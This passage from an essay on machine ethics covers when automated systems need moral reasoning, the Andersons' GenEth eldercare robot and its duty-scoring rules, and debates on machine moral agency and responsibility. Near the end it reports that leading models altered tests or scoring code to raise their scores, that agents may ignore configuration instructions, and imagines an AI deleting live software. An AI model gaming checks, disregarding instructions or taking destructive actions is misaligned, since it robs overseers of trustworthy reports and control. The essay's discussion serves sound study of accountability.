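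Fossa's test fits the clinic quite well. A receptionist who reads the next name off a list barely uses moral agency, so a program that does the same takes over very little of it. But deciding which of two sick people needs the appointment more is a moral judgement, and a program that replaces the receptionist in that task takes over the judgement. Automation complicates the test because it can change the task. A bank teller has to be honest because she could pocket some of the money, but that demand disappeared when banks installed cash machines, which can't be tempted. A good teller may also notice that an old man is emptying his account while a stranger on the phone tells him what to say. The need to notice this remained, and the machines didn't meet it. We therefore need to know both whether a job had moral demands and which of them survive automation.

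The philosopher Alejandro Rosas uses the cash machine to show how much a machine can do without moral reasoning. Its programmers used a principle of honesty to derive instructions of the form "if the facts are these, do this", but the program itself doesn't use or represent that principle. Rosas thinks the care robots of his day could work the same way, because a patient's needs are facts that a robot can detect and respond to. He makes a possible exception for a robot that must make patients feel cared for, as a friend would, because it might need some moral reasoning to balance their treatment against their feelings.

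In his view, Corti differs from a cash machine mainly because it is less reliable about the facts. If it could recognise heart attacks as well as a person can, it could send ambulances by itself and still need no ethics. That sounds right as long as there are enough ambulances. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two people ring when only one ambulance is free. The first caller has a 60% chance of having a heart attack and lives 20 minutes away, while the second has a 40% chance and lives five minutes away. An ambulance saves half of all heart attack patients if it takes five minutes and a tenth if it takes 20. Going to the first caller therefore saves 0.06 lives on average, and going to the second saves 0.2. A rule that favours the likelier heart attack would send the ambulance to the first caller, even though going to the second saves more lives on average. But a rule that saves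 the most lives will regularly put people who live far from the ambulance station at a disadvantage.

We couldn't work out which rule is fairer just by getting more accurate information. But the service could choose one in advance, after a proper debate about rural patients, and the machine would only need to apply it. So Rosas is right that the machine could manage without moral reasoning, provided somebody has already done it. He expects this arrangement to fail when machines can learn about any subject and move freely in the world, because no list of rules could cover everything they might meet.

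Erica Neely, also a philosopher, agrees that the answer depends on the machine's function. She thinks Corti probably needs no moral reasoning because it has one simple job, though she doubts that having some would interfere with that job. A general-purpose system would face all kinds of situations, some of them moral, and nobody could supervise each one. She puts toasters and microwaves at one end of a spectrum and true artificial intelligence at the other, and admits that it is hard to say whether machines in the middle need moral reasoning.

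Neely also considers it implausible that development will stop partway along the spectrum, since people tend to build things simply because they can. Winfield disagrees about explicit ethical agents. He thinks they are not inevitable, whereas implicit ones, whose good behaviour is built in, are both inevitable and welcome. Both may be partly right, since people may build ever more general machines, as Neely expects, without giving them explicit ethics.

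### Toasters and triage nurses

The most detailed reply to the critics is *Making Moral Machines*, by the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan. They agree that a toaster that might burn someone only needs to be reliable and safe. But they think the critics wrongly conclude that because some dangerous machines don't need moral reasoning, none do. In their view, whether a machine should reason morally depends on what it is for and where people use it.

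They describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. In the first, doing nothing allows harm. For example, a safe robot won't pull you out of a river, although it won't push you in. In the second, the machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would if there were too little medicine for everyone. In the third, safety conflicts with another value, as when a competent patient refuses her tablets. They add the condition that leaving the judgement to a person must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

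The clinic's booking program meets the second description every time it chooses between two patients. It is less clear whether it meets the added condition. When a car must brake within a second, there is no time for a person to decide, but a clinic with an empty slot on Thursday can usually wait ten minutes for a receptionist to decide. If "too inefficient" only means that a person would cost more, nearly every automated decision will qualify, because saving money is a common reason to automate. Formosa and Ryan need a stricter condition to keep their position moderate.

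Formosa and Ryan's example of a machine that could already reason morally is also doubtful. When their car can't avoid a crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group in order to maximise happiness. They call it a very simple explicit ethical agent. But a car that utilitarian designers had programmed only to count and swerve would behave in exactly the same way, and Rosas would say that the principle was in the designers' heads. They acknowledge that there are marginal cases between implicit and explicit agents, and this looks like one of them, although Formosa and Ryan use it to show that explicit agents are within reach.

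Another way to avoid the need for moral reasoning is to restrict where a machine works. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of AlphaGo, a program whose moves surprise even its makers but harm nobody, because it only plays the board game Go. Robbins later compared this with a dishwasher, which avoids the problems of a walking, dish-washing robot by working inside a box. For a self-driving car, the box would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people outside the zone would still depend on human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside it, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in.

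In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, the business ethicists Alejo Sison and Dulce Redín (2021) reject the idea that machines have to face such choices, calling it a "false inevitability". They argue that self-driving cars and robotic triage nurses will make moral decisions only if people put them in a position to do so, and that the law can forbid this, just as it forbids selling guns to children. If a robot might fail to rescue someone from a river, we could keep people away from the bank or build a separate rescue robot. Sison and Redín also argue, from Aristotle's account of voluntary action, that a machine can't be a moral agent because its goals come from outside it. This argument doesn't depend on how much harm the machine can do.

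Sison and Redín are right that nobody has to put an automated triage nurse on a ward. But if the robotic nurse doesn't decide who gets the medicine, somebody else has to. The rescue robot doesn't avoid the problem either, because if two people fell in, it would have to go to one of them first. In 2021 they thought that commercial pressure for self-driving cars was waning, yet by late 2025 Waymo had thousands of them on the roads. Human involvement doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the human assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

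### What to leave out and what to let in

A workable threshold for moral significance would have to exclude the kettle but include some choices that cause no physical injury. One test is whether the machine selects between options that differ morally in ways its designers could reasonably have foreseen. An ordinary kettle has no such options, and neither does a fridge that only keeps milk cold. The booking program clearly does, and so does a fridge that selects which of its owner's shopping records to send to an insurer, even though the manufacturer wrote the rule. The test also has to cover harm through inaction, as in the river case, and wrongs that injure nobody, such as feeding a patient who has refused food or making some people wait longer than others.

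The threshold for giving a machine moral reasoning should be much higher. Such reasoning makes sense only if the right decision varies from case to case in ways that designers can't cover with a rule, and no person could make the decision in time. A cash machine doesn't meet the first requirement. The lunch robot might meet both, if nobody answered its call for help.

The clinic probably doesn't meet the second. If its program makes 3,000 bookings a week and a receptionist spends a minute on each, checking them all would take 50 hours, a little more than one full-time job. People could never check every decision made by a self-driving fleet that passes crosswalks billions of times a year. The clinic could save most of those hours by having the program make the easy bookings and pass the hard ones to the receptionist. But then the program would have to recognise which bookings are hard, which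 is half of the ability Scheutz wanted robots to have.

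## How can a machine be built to weigh duties in every ordinary action?

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have designed an eldercare robot that must continually weigh its duties. It has to respect the patient's wishes, follow the doctor's instructions, avoid harm, watch for signs that the patient is incapacitated, offer help, and keep its battery charged enough to do these things. The Andersons suspect that some people reject machine ethics because they assume that every ethical dilemma is a matter of life and death. In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, they answer that many are not. They say that the robot faces an ethical dilemma every time it weighs its duties, which would include deciding whether to go and charge.

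A Scientific American article describes two residents of an assisted-living facility who both want the television remote at eleven in the morning. The robot gives it to one of them and explains to the other that he watched his favourite show the day before. Nobody's health is at risk, but the robot could easily have been unfair.

### Scoring an action

The method starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend ought to turn up, but not if she passes a car crash on the way and can help the victims. Ross gave no formula for working out which duty is weightier, and his followers have generally said that we can just see it in particular cases.

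The Andersons try to infer a rule from such cases. *MedEthEx* (Anderson et al.) presents their early system as an adviser for health care workers. It learned rules from dilemmas in medical ethics. Its successor, GenEth, can do the same in any field where ethicists supply the cases.

Each possible action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The further the number is from zero, the greater the satisfaction or violation. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give the example of a robot that can either notify a member of staff or keep quiet when a resident refuses his medicine. Notifying scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting the resident's autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and 1.

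To compare the two actions, the program subtracts one set of scores from the other. Notifying scores 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. These differences don't settle what the robot should do, but if ethicists agree that notifying is right, the program learns that in this case a 2-point improvement on harm outweighs a 2-point loss on autonomy.

### Learning a rule from six drives

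*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) gives the clearest account of how the machine learns, using the example of a car that can take control from its driver. In the first of six cases, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control would do no better at preventing a collision or staying in lane, and it would override the driver, so the car should leave her alone. In the second case, the driver is weaving in and out of her lane with nothing ahead. Taking control is 2 points better on staying in lane and 2 points worse on autonomy, and the ethicist says the car should take control.

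GenEth starts with a rule under which all actions are equally good. It also reverses each case to get a wrong answer, such as taking control from the driver who has just avoided the object. It then raises the minimum scores in the rule, step by step, until the rule rejects all the wrong answers. If the rule also rejects a right answer, GenEth adds an alternative condition that accepts it.

After the first case, the rule is that one action is preferable to another if it is no more than 1 point worse for the driver's autonomy. This rules out taking control, which was 2 points worse. The rule fails in the second case, where the right action is 2 points worse for autonomy. Under GenEth's new rule, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 point worse on staying in lane and no more than 1 point worse on autonomy.

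This technique, inductive logic programming, looks for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The Andersons prefer it to statistical methods because it can work with very few examples and people can read the resulting rules. It also exposes contradictions. If ethicists give different verdicts on two cases with identical scores, they have to find a feature they left out or use a finer scale.

With all six cases, GenEth produces a rule that the car should stay in its lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be speeding to save a life. The exact rule has a gap, however. Suppose a driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and the car could take control and swerve into an empty lane. Under the rule, swerving is preferable because it better prevents harm, but not swerving is also preferable because it keeps the car in its lane. Either advantage is enough,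 so the two actions count as equally good.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine the rule. One more case would probably fix this problem, since no ethicist would hesitate over how to judge it, but someone has to think of that case first.

### From a rule to a robot

The eldercare robot is a Nao, a small humanoid. According to the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*, it costs about $9,000, and the roboticist Vincent Berenz installed the Andersons' program in it. The program's first version had three duties: to minimise harm, maximise good and respect the patient's autonomy.

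The slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* describe a version with seven duties and six possible actions: charging, reminding the patient about medicine, engaging with the patient, warning a patient who refuses, notifying an overseer, and looking for tasks. The robot keeps track of ten facts, such as whether its battery is low, whether a reminder is due and whether the patient has been still for a long time. It uses these facts to score every action on every duty, then sorts the actions with the learned rule and carries out the top one. If several tie for first, it may do any of them. It can repeat this process about ten times a second.

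In one table from the slides, reminding the patient scores 1 for honouring commitments and −1 for staying ready, while charging the battery scores the reverse. The two actions score the same on the other five duties. The robot reminds the patient, so the rule must rank honouring commitments above staying ready, at least when the scores differ by this much.

The Andersons also imagine a longer day for ETHEL, a robot that visits the residents of a care home. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and ETHEL accepts this because respecting his wishes outweighs the small benefit of taking it now. By the second reminder, a doctor has warned that he will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When he ignores ETHEL again, it finds a nurse. ETHEL's battery has been running down throughout, and returning to the charger eventually becomes its best action.

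### A tablet and a low battery

A smaller example, with invented figures, shows how the ranking can change. A robot's battery is low, and a resident who has asked for an hour's peace is due to take a tablet. The robot can remind him, go and charge, or stand by. The table gives two sets of scores for preventing harm, one for a vitamin tablet and one for a Parkinson's medicine that he must take on time.

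| Action | Prevent harm (vitamin) | Prevent harm (Parkinson's medicine) | Stay ready | Respect his wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind him | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Go and charge | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Stand by | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the robot has learned that one action is preferable to another if the first is either at least 2 points better on preventing harm, or no more than 1 point worse on preventing harm and at least as good on the other two duties. This rule is invented too, but it has the same form as the one GenEth learned for medication reminders.

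If the tablet is a vitamin, the robot goes to charge. Charging ranks above reminding him because it is only 1 point worse on harm and better on everything else, and above standing by, which is no better on anything. Reminding him ranks last, below standing by, because a late vitamin does too little harm to justify disturbing him.

If the tablet is the Parkinson's medicine, reminding him scores 3 points better on harm than either alternative, so it ranks first. Charging ranks second and standing by third.

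A robot that added up the scores would get this second case wrong. Charging would total −1 and reminding −2, so it would charge while the resident missed his medicine. Giving harm more weight would fix this example, but Anderson and Anderson say they proved in earlier work that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties. Their rules therefore consist of conditions instead of a formula for a total.

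### What the tests covered

To check GenEth's rules, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test," based on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and on each question a majority agreed with it.

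One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it 95 out of 112 times, or about 85%. A more important limit is that GenEth had learned its rules from about 60% of the questions, so only about 11 were new to it. The result is encouraging, but 11 questions are a small test for a method meant to guide a robot all day.

The questions also described each situation in words, so they couldn't test whether a robot would understand what it saw. A resident who hasn't moved for an hour may be unconscious, asleep or reading. The right scores depend on which it is, and even a rule that every ethicist accepts will give the wrong answer if the robot misjudges the situation.

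In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report implementing the method in both a simulated robot and a real one. This shows that the method can control a machine, which many proposals in machine ethics have not shown. It doesn't show how residents would fare after living with the robot for a year, and the account of ETHEL's day in the care home is fictional.

### A fourth glass of wine

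Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what a care robot should do when a patient who has had three glasses of wine asks for a fourth. He would enjoy it now, but it might be bad for him in the long run.

The Andersons welcome the example because it fits their method. Respect for the patient's autonomy favours bringing the wine, and the duty to prevent harm may count against it. They add that the patient's doctor should have a say. She may have told the robot to contact her if he starts drinking heavily, because that could be a sign of depression or the alcohol could react dangerously with his medicines. In that case the robot should call her instead of bringing the wine.

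This is a good answer when the doctor has left instructions, but then she has already done most of the difficult thinking. If she has left none, the robot still has to decide what to do when an adult wants something legal that may be bad for him. The Andersons' test suggests that ethicists would find this case harder. The ethicists disagreed with the system most about whether a health care worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind, which is also a conflict between a patient's wishes and his health.

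For Neely, the answer again depends on what the robot is for. If the patient has agreed to a robot that looks after his health, he has accepted some interference, and the robot should probably refuse to bring the wine. If the robot only fetches things he can't reach, it should bring it, just as a grabber picks up whatever its owner points it at. If he is dying and his care is meant to keep him comfortable, the harm to his health may hardly matter. Poulsen would always put well-being ahead of pleasure, which seems too strict for the dying man.

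GenEth could represent the robot's purpose and the patient's prognosis by changing the scores, and ethicists could add cases about each. But when a patient asks for wine, even doing nothing is a response. The Andersons say that machines should not act on their own where ethicists disagree. A robot that lives with someone can't always follow that advice, because it makes the person wait while it contacts someone who can decide.

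### Where do the numbers come from?

One objection is that the robot's designers have already made the moral decisions by choosing the duties and the scores. In the vitamin example, the robot charges itself because a missed tablet scores −1 for harm. If the designers had chosen −2, it would have given the reminder instead. No experiment can show which number is correct, and two careful people could easily choose different ones.

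The Andersons partly answer this with GenEth. It works with an ethicist to derive duties from the features that matter in each case, instead of starting from a built-in list. People can also inspect its scores. If the robot wakes a resident for a vitamin, someone can find the condition that led to this, trace it to the cases it came from, and argue about them. That is an advantage over a system whose priorities nobody can read. But an ethicist still has to say which features matter and how much, and a programmer has to decide how a low battery affects the scores.

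More people could take part in those choices, though people would still have to make them. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the research to find out which values matter for robots in healthcare, education and the home, then asked two focus groups of technology ethics experts to check their list. Care home residents might put more emphasis on being left alone and less on safety. Engineers have also simulated an eldercare robot whose character its operators can adjust, since people's expectations vary from place to place.

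### Does agreement leave out the hard cases?

If GenEth learns only from cases on which ethicists agree, it may learn only what everybody already knew. The Andersons accept part of this. They think ethics looks more contested than it is because people spend their time discussing hard cases rather than settled ones. They also expect people to agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another.

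They seem right about much of daily care. Hardly anyone thinks a robot should let a man miss his Parkinson's medicine so that it can recharge. Easy cases can also be useful together, because a rule that fits 20 of them may settle one that nobody has considered. A machine that reliably gets the easy cases right would be worth having for ordinary decisions, though the swerving car shows that even this is difficult.

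The method would let the clinic's booking program make only some decisions. Ethicists would agree that a patient with a suspected melanoma should go ahead of one with a mild rash. They might well disagree about two patients with similar needs when one has missed her last four appointments. By the Andersons' standard, the program should leave that choice to a person. Such pairs are common on real waiting lists, so the receptionist would still have many decisions to make.

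### Is it only scheduling?

A robot's trip to the charger may just be scheduling, not an ethical dilemma. Robot vacuum cleaners return to their docks when their batteries are low, and nobody thinks they are weighing duties. If we renamed the columns in the table "priority A", "priority B" and "priority C", the eldercare robot would behave as before. Rosas, who thinks that simple care robots need no moral reasoning, could say that the ethicists did the reasoning when they judged the cases.

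The names still matter to the people who set the numbers. A nurse can say that a score for harm is too low for a Parkinson's patient, but she can't say much about a score for "priority A". The names also make the robot an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, at least on paper, because it represents its duties and uses them to choose. It is harder to say whether this amounts to more than sorting a list, and we can't tell from the robot's behaviour alone.

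The Andersons write that in a true dilemma, two or more duties pull in different directions. This suggests that charging poses a dilemma only when somebody needs the robot while its battery is low. At three in the morning, with everyone asleep and no reminders due, nothing counts against charging. Even when somebody does need the robot, staying charged matters mainly because a robot with a flat battery can't remind anyone or fetch a nurse, so a designer could leave out the duty to stay ready and count the risk under harm.

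The Andersons have narrowed their claim too. *GENETH*, in a 2013 version, held that ethical principles should guide "all behavior" of autonomous systems. A year later the Andersons wrote of "ethically significant behavior", though they still included some very basic choices, such as whether a machine stays awake or goes to sleep to save energy. Their robot weighs its duties when it decides whether to charge or to remind a resident about his medicine. It doesn't weigh them again for each step it takes across the room, because the Andersons don't consider the smaller actions that carry out a goal ethically significant in themselves.

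## Can a machine choose morally without understanding, and if not, whose choice is it?

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought this kind of honesty had no moral worth. A cash machine also pays out the right sum, and it has no motive at all. Several philosophers argue that a machine can't make a moral choice, however good its results, because it doesn't understand what it is doing. If they are right, the choice belongs either to a person who acted earlier or to nobody. Others think that moral understanding doesn't require consciousness, or that a moral agent doesn't need a mind.

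### A landmine that picks its victims

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defend the widespread dislike of weapons that select their own targets. They argue first that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. They think judging well takes at least one of four abilities: adjusting principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together, seeing certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, or having moral experiences that feel a certain way. They think robots can't have any of these, even in principle, so no robot could reproduce human moral judgement.

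This argument is harder to accept now that many programs learn from examples instead of following moral rules that somebody wrote. Purves and colleagues could answer that a learning program still carries out a formal procedure. But a brain may do the same, and few would conclude that people therefore lack moral judgement.

Their other argument applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. To act for a reason, an agent has to take something as a reason. On some accounts this means believing that it counts in favour of the act, and on others it means finding it salient when thinking about what to do. A machine has no such attitudes, so it can't act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. To show this matters, they imagine two soldiers who both obey the laws of war. One is a sociopath who doesn't care about right and wrong, and the other is a racist who enlisted because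 he wanted to kill people of a certain ethnicity. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war. If the soldiers' reasons matter, it also matters that an autonomous weapon has none.

Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh the objection, so their conclusion is fairly modest. They discuss a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary landmine, it would face the objection because it would choose whom to kill, but it could still be better overall. This position seems honest but slightly odd, since the objection would presumably apply to a booking program that took account of which of two patients was sicker, but not to one that drew lots between them.

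### Pain and a life history

The philosopher Carissa Véliz gives a different account of what machines lack. Her *Moral zombies* (2021) compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that are just like people except that they have no experiences. She thinks algorithms have no experiences either. In her view, nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is. An algorithm feels nothing, so it can't value anything, and a being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons. She concludes that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable, and therefore not moral agents.

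Véliz says an algorithm's values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. The Andersons' eldercare robot comes close to this description, since it might score a missed Parkinson's tablet at −3. In Véliz's view, the robot doesn't understand what the −3 means.

The premise about pain is open to question. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still learn that it is wrong to hurt others. Véliz could reply that they know grief, fear and disappointment, and can draw on those experiences to understand why. That is a good reply about people, but it also shows that understanding can extend beyond the harms someone has felt, and it is hard to say how far. Her argument also fits some wrongs better than others. It is plausible that you need to have suffered to grasp what is bad about torture, but less plausible that you need this to grasp that someone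 has jumped a queue.

Robert Sparrow argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not". Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it. A sum has the same answer whoever does it, but a daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home can't simply look up what other people concluded. Sparrow also thinks the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If a nurse who had cared for her own parents advised the daughter, we would listen differently than if the advice came from someone who had only read about it. A machine has no such life to draw on, so Sparrow concludes that engineers could build only a shallow imitation of ethics.

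*Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that even a machine trained on enough of people's moral judgements to predict them reliably would lack moral knowledge, because that knowledge comes from relationships and a social life that artificial agents can't have.

Sparrow's argument is convincing about the daughter, but less so about the clinic. When two patients want the same appointment, the receptionist's life history adds little to the claim that the sicker one should go first, and we hope every receptionist would give the same answer. If ethics is always personal, then much of the fair administration that people do isn't quite ethics either, which seems too strong a conclusion.

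### Morality without a mind

In their 2004 article on artificial agents, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to avoid the question of minds. They imagine watching two entities in a hospital on a security camera. Both respond to a patient's condition, change what they do without prompting, and revise their methods based on past treatments. One of them then kills the patient and the other cures her. Floridi and Sanders call both moral agents before adding that one is human and the other is artificial, and that the camera doesn't show which is which.

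Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality". It lets us say that a program behaved badly without first working out whether it has feelings or free will. It also suggests that we monitor and modify a bad program, disconnect it, or delete it. But we already do such things to faulty machines that nobody calls moral agents. Véliz and Sparrow could accept everything Floridi and Sanders say about the two entities and still refuse to call the artificial one a moral agent. The disagreement is partly about what "moral agent" means and partly about whether an agent without understanding can be responsible for what it did. Floridi and Sanders don't claim that it can.

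Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, poses a harder challenge to the sceptics because she accepts their high standard for moral agency. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. It must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. She argues that an agent could meet these conditions even if there were nothing it felt like to be that agent. It would still need what philosophers call access consciousness, which means having information it can use in memory and reasoning.

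Semler argues that intentional action doesn't require felt experience, because the beliefs, desires and intentions it depends on don't require it either. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport for Zurich because of it, without feeling anything in particular. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without the desire feeling like anything. Semler also thinks some moral concepts, such as equality, have no obvious connection with feelings, though she grants that others are more closely tied to them.

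One could object that the woman and the teacher are both conscious. Perhaps the woman's belief about Switzerland counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind, and a being that could never bring anything to mind would have no beliefs. Semler points out that none of the leading theories of belief includes this requirement. They explain belief in terms of internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or a state's causes and effects. This supports Semler's argument, although someone who thinks consciousness is essential may conclude that the theories are incomplete.

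Semler and Véliz disagree most clearly about the zombie. In a podcast interview, *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), Semler says that a zombie would be a moral agent, so she has to deny that anyone must have felt pain to understand why causing it is wrong. Véliz has to deny that a being could be a moral agent just because it recognised people's suffering, weighed it against other reasons, acted accordingly and explained itself afterwards as well as any conscious person could. Floridi and Sanders deny more than either of them, since they don't think a moral agent needs to act for reasons or be responsible. Semler seems more convincing about fairness and Véliz about cruelty, so moral understanding may not be a single ability.

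They disagree less about the machines that exist. Semler told Byford that no current AI system is close to being a moral agent, and that the only sure way she knows to produce one is to have a child and raise it. The booking program would therefore fail her test too. In her view, it lacks the ability to understand and act on moral reasons, and feelings alone would not give it that ability.

### The car feels nothing either

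None of these arguments depends on how often a machine makes a decision, how much is at stake or whether anyone notices. A self-driving car that swerves to hit one person instead of five has never felt pain, has no life history and takes nothing as a reason. If lacking these things prevents the booking program from making a moral choice, it prevents the car from making one too.

People may find this harder to accept about the car because they imagine themselves driving it. In the tunnel dilemma, they ask what they would do, and for them it would be a moral choice. Few people imagine themselves in the place of the clinic's booking program, but a person in that place would also be making a moral choice when deciding which of two sick people must wait.

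If a machine can't act for the right reasons, that failing may be worse when it kills someone than when it delays an appointment, but it is present in both cases. Purves and colleagues hope that their objections to autonomous weapons don't also apply to driverless cars, though they admit this may be unavoidable. They point out that the advantage of such cars would come from making fewer factual and practical mistakes, not from being better at morality. A booking program that never loses a referral could have the same kind of advantage.

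They also remark that asking what the car should do in a dilemma can sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. They suggest it might be more precise to ask what the car's programmers should have designed it to do. Unlike an avalanche, the car has programmers, so we can look for the choice in their design decisions.

### Before Thursday morning

In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computers are "moral entities but not moral agents". On the traditional account, an agent has mental states such as intentions, acts outwardly, does so because of those mental states, has an effect on the world, and affects someone who can benefit or suffer. She thought computers could meet all of these conditions except the intention to act, which she traced to an agent's freedom.

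Johnson saw a moral difference between a computer and a landslide. Both behave out of necessity, but people made the computer and use it for a purpose. She argued that when someone acts with a machine, we should assess the designer, the machine and the user together. At the clinic, the software company decided that the program could score patients on how likely they are to attend. The manager decided to use that score, and the program applied it to the two patients. If we assessed only the program, we would miss what the company and the manager contributed, and even assessing the manager alone would leave out that she chose from settings somebody else had designed.

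In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids contrasted the driver in a trolley case, who has to decide alone and in a moment, with the engineers, lawyers, regulators and others who can decide together, in advance, how self-driving cars should handle accidents. These people have time to gather evidence and argue. On this view, people make the most important moral decision when they plan the system, and the car later carries out their plan.

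If the real choice at the clinic was to count past attendance, somebody made it once, months before the slot opened on Thursday morning, perhaps in a short meeting. It applied to every patient who would ever use the clinic, so it was also a larger choice than Thursday's decision about two people. It may have been just as hard to see, because a setting for "attendance likelihood" doesn't look like a policy about whose illness matters.

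AIhub has published a forceful version of this answer, which holds that any apparent decision by a machine results from objectives and limits that people chose. If an AI system deletes a company's live software, for example, a person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. This usefully corrects the excuse that the computer did it. But a person who gives a system permission to delete files does not thereby choose which files it deletes.

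### The patients at the end of the alphabet

Suppose the booking program sometimes finds two patients with equal scores. It offers the slot to whoever comes first in the list, which happens to be alphabetical. If this occurs in 5% of 3,000 weekly bookings, the program decides 150 bookings a week by surname. A patient called Zimmerman loses almost every tie, though the designer never thought about ties or meant to disadvantage her.

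The designer chose to sort the list, probably because it made names easier to find, and this outcome followed. It would be strange to say that he chose the outcome too. But he can't defend himself just by saying that he never considered it, and neither can a receptionist who automatically serves the nearer person. If an ordinary review would have found the problem, he should have found it. We can therefore hold someone answerable for an outcome he didn't choose. When a case was unforeseen, it is often more useful to ask what the designer should have checked than to look for a choice he made.

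Learned behaviour makes it harder to say whose choice it is. Suppose a program learns from old records that people from one part of town often miss appointments. They miss them because the bus is unreliable, but the program only has their addresses and attendance, and it begins to pass them over. Nobody wrote a rule against that neighbourhood, so reading the code won't reveal one.

Testing helps, but no team could consider every case. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient allow more than a million combinations. At 3,000 bookings a week, it would take almost seven years to see each combination once, even if none repeated. Deep Medical's no-show software uses about 200 factors, which allow far more combinations.

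In 2004 Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine learns to behave in ways that its makers can't predict, so that it seems unfair to blame them. One answer is that the makers chose to release a machine they couldn't predict. Someone who lets a large dog off its lead in a playground chooses to risk it biting a child, even if she doesn't intend the bite. The designers of the booking program likewise chose which records to train it on, what goal to give it, and how much testing was enough. We can blame them if they never compared waiting times between neighbourhoods.

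But this answer won't always identify someone to blame. If they did compare neighbourhoods, tested for everything a careful team would think of, and kept watching after release, a harmful pattern that still got through might be nobody's fault, just as brakes sometimes fail on well-maintained cars. Someone would still have a duty to fix the pattern and help the people it harmed, even if nobody had made a bad choice.

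### Choices that nobody noticed making

A more recent example is AI agents that write software. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that an agent adding a feature to a program also settles things that look like technical details, such as how long the feature keeps people's data, whether it logs personal information, and whether a blind person can use it with a screen reader. The agent then submits its changes in a pull request, which is a proposal for a developer to approve. The developer may approve it without anyone having made those choices deliberately.

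Johnson's answer fits this case less well than it fit the booking program. The company that trained the agent didn't know about the feature, the developer requested it without mentioning data, and the reviewer saw only code. All three contributed, but none considered whether the software should keep a customer's address for 30 days or forever. In the terms of earlier sections, the decision is morally significant, but perhaps nobody has made an answerable choice.

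Cheong and colleagues searched the PhilPapers index in October 2026 for work on AI agents and ethics that professional philosophers had published since 2023, and narrowed 46 results to 33 papers. They identified eight broad themes from 847 passages. These included responsibility, delegation and the nature of AI agency. They used the themes to develop research questions and practical advice for software teams.

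Cheong and colleagues consider ethical fading especially relevant. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick introduced the term for the way people can lose sight of the moral side of their decisions. An agent could encourage this by picking a default, because the reviewer then sees a line of code instead of a question. Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams name the kinds of choices an agent must refer to a person, and that the agent list in each pull request every choice the task left open. They also recommend proposals short enough for one person to read, and a second reviewer when a proposal involves one of the named choices.

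This advice turns an unnoticed default into someone's choice. A reviewer who reads "customer data: kept indefinitely" and clicks approve can no longer say that the matter never came up. But nobody has tested the advice with software teams, and it could give reviewers too much to read. If a team's agents submit 40 proposals a day and each lists ten open choices, reviewers have 400 choices to consider daily, and most would soon stop reading them. The list therefore has to be short, so the people who write it have to predict which details will matter.

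They also suggest that teams add automatic checks where possible, because an agent may not follow the instructions in its configuration file. Reviewers should look for changes to the tests, since researchers at METR have reported that leading models altered tests or scoring code to raise their scores. Finally, teams should record which agent and settings produced each change and who approved it, because writing "the agent decided" in a report doesn't identify anyone accountable.

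That phrase is tempting partly because the word "agent" has two meanings. IVADO (2026) notes that AI researchers often use it without implying any inner life or moral responsibility, whereas philosophers usually mean a member of a moral and political community. People who move between the two meanings may unintentionally attribute choices and even intentions to software. Cheong and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether such language makes people hold companies less responsible. The experiment would be worth doing because we can currently only guess how much the wording matters.

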